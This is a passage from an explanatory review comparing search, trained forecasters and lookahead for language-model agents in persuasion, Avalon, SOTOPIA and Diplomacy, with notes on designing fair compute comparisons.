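| General search, 30 simulations | 38% | $0.78 |
| Search designed for the task, 5 simulations | 31% | $0.47 |
| Search designed for the task, 30 simulations | 42% | $0.74 |
| GPT-4 with forecasts | 47% | $0.87 |

The task-specific search for persuasion was GDP-Zero. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so the lead of 47% over 42% in Avalon could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the forecaster matched or beat the long searches in about a tenth of the time. The 5-simulation searches took about as long as the forecaster and did much worse, so for the same computing time, learning in advance what usually happens worked better than simulating a few possibilities on the spot.

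The forecaster may also have had more information about the donor. It learned from 2,500 earlier conversations with simulated donors, while the search programs had to predict this skeptical donor's responses without those examples. That is an advantage of learning, but it would shrink if the donor changed.

The table doesn't show that an external component is better than training the speaker, because the systems used different base models. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their comparison. The trained policy was GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, and they report that it often produced nonsense. GPT-4 did better at persuasion with no training and no forecaster.

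The form of the forecasts also mattered. When the network gave GPT-4 only the chance of overall success, the system won 25% of Avalon games and raised $0.53, about the same as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 needed forecasts of what might go wrong to come up with a better strategy, even though an accurate value for each possible utterance is in theory enough for a policy to choose well.

In the study's web-shopping task, one model, Agent Q, combined training with search. It was a Mixtral model trained on preferences between good and bad shopping attempts, and it searched before each action. It bought a fully suitable product 35% of the time with 5 simulations and 48% with 30. Longer search thus still helped the trained model considerably, although a shopping site is far more predictable than a person.

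### Looking one reply ahead

More recent models can reason privately before they speak, so they might already plan ahead without a separate planner. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a very short lookahead to four general-purpose models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The model drafts an action. A predictor, which can be a different language model, then describes what would probably happen next, including what the other person would think and how they might interpret the action. The model uses this prediction to revise its draft.

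They tested this in 100 simulations on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, with GPT-4o always playing the partner. Most combinations of speaker and predictor improved, by up to 18%, while some stayed about the same or got worse. The combination of o1 as speaker and o3 as predictor improved, so even a model that reasons before it speaks can benefit from an explicit forecast of its partner's reaction. This combination gained more in competitive scenarios than in cooperative ones.

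Conversing well and forecasting conversations turned out to be different skills. GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 as a speaker and Llama 4 only 4.52, but they were almost equally useful as predictors (6.34 and 6.36). A model's success in conversation is therefore weaker evidence that it foresees how the conversation will go, as the *GameTalk* results also suggested.

The design is better than He and colleagues' in one respect, because the predictors were not the model that played the partner. But the baseline speaker had no predictor, so some of the gain may come from writing a second draft. Asking the speaker to revise its message without a forecast would separate the two effects. The speakers were also commercial and open models with no special training on the outcomes of conversations, so the result doesn't show how much lookahead would add after such training.

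### Diplomacy with and without talking

Researchers can run Diplomacy with or without negotiation, which helps separate planning on a board from planning around people. In *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), o1 finished a four-player game with 17 supply centers, the cities that decide the game, when nobody could talk, and with 10 when players could negotiate. With negotiation, o1-preview, an earlier version, fell from 15 to 11, while GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 16.

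Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupted o1's reasoning, but their other measurements don't fit this well. With negotiation, 85% of o1's ordinary moves succeeded, compared with 70% without it, and 83% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 44%, so o1 was apparently giving better orders but gaining less from them.

o1 may have agreed to too much peace. In a separate analysis of six-player games, it sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, compared with about three for GPT-4o and one for DeepSeek-R1. That explanation fits less well for o1-preview, which sent only two peaceful messages for every hostile one and still lost ground. Talking also lets the other players cooperate against whoever is winning. The supply-center counts appear to describe one game in each condition, so luck could have played a large part.

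Duffy and colleagues ran more games and found a similar pattern. Each model they tested played 20 games as France against six copies of a small open model, and earned points for surviving, holding supply centers and winning early. Without negotiation, o3 outscored Kimi-K2, a large open model, by 3.1 points. With negotiation, its lead was 0.65 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Other players stayed friendly to o3 even as its army grew, and the researchers suggest that these good relationships made it less likely to take territory from its allies.

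Both studies suggest that skill at planning moves doesn't automatically carry over to a game where players talk. A planner that searches the board would need to predict how a broken promise affects future cooperation. Cicero's designers evidently recognized this, since they had it take account of the conversation. The models in these studies are now more than a year old, and newer ones may handle alliances better.

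Duffy and colleagues also found that simple instructions alone can greatly change a model's strategy. Their small models wasted many turns holding their positions. Prompting one of them to attack aggressively raised its wins as France from 3 out of 10 games to 9 out of 10. Researchers who credit training or search with teaching strategy should therefore also test an untrained model given the winning strategy in a sentence or two.

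### What a fair comparison would require

Search and training use computation at different times, which makes it hard to define an equal amount for each. With both training and search, Lewis and colleagues' network exchanged an average of 7.2 messages with each person. If it wrote half of them and imagined 50 conversations before each, it ran about 180 simulations per negotiation. Search would therefore simulate as many conversations in about 23 negotiations as the 4,086 used in training. This comparison is rough, because imagined conversations start partway through and training also has to update the weights. Training takes much less computation for a company that holds thousands of conversations a day, but search may be the better choice for a single important negotiation, particularly if the partner is unlike any in training.

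To test whether a trained model's weights contain the strategy, a comparison should give the model as much computation per reply as the planner. A planner that makes ten times as many calls to a language model can be expected to do better than a model that replies immediately, even if its planning is poor, because it has more chances to produce a good message. The trained model could use the added computation to reason privately, or to write several drafts and choose one.

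The base model matters just as much. EPO and *Social World Models* did not change the speaker's weights, and He and colleagues trained only the network that picked the moves. Hong and colleagues compared a trained GPT-2 with an untrained GPT-4. So these later experiments don't show how much a planner adds to a modern language model that has itself learned from the outcomes of conversations. Lewis and colleagues tested this directly, but with a network that was tiny by current standards and a partner that seldom walked away.

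The cologne buyer would be a good model for repeating this comparison. Liu and colleagues present it as needing no external modules. An experimenter could test this by having both the trained and the untrained buyer draft ten messages at each turn, simulate the seller's responses, and send the message with the most profitable simulated outcome. The simulated seller should run on a different model from the seller in the test, or the planner will be trying out messages on a copy of its opponent. If planning helped the trained buyer only a little, the results for the untrained buyer would show whether this was because of what the trained buyer had learned or because the planner was poor.
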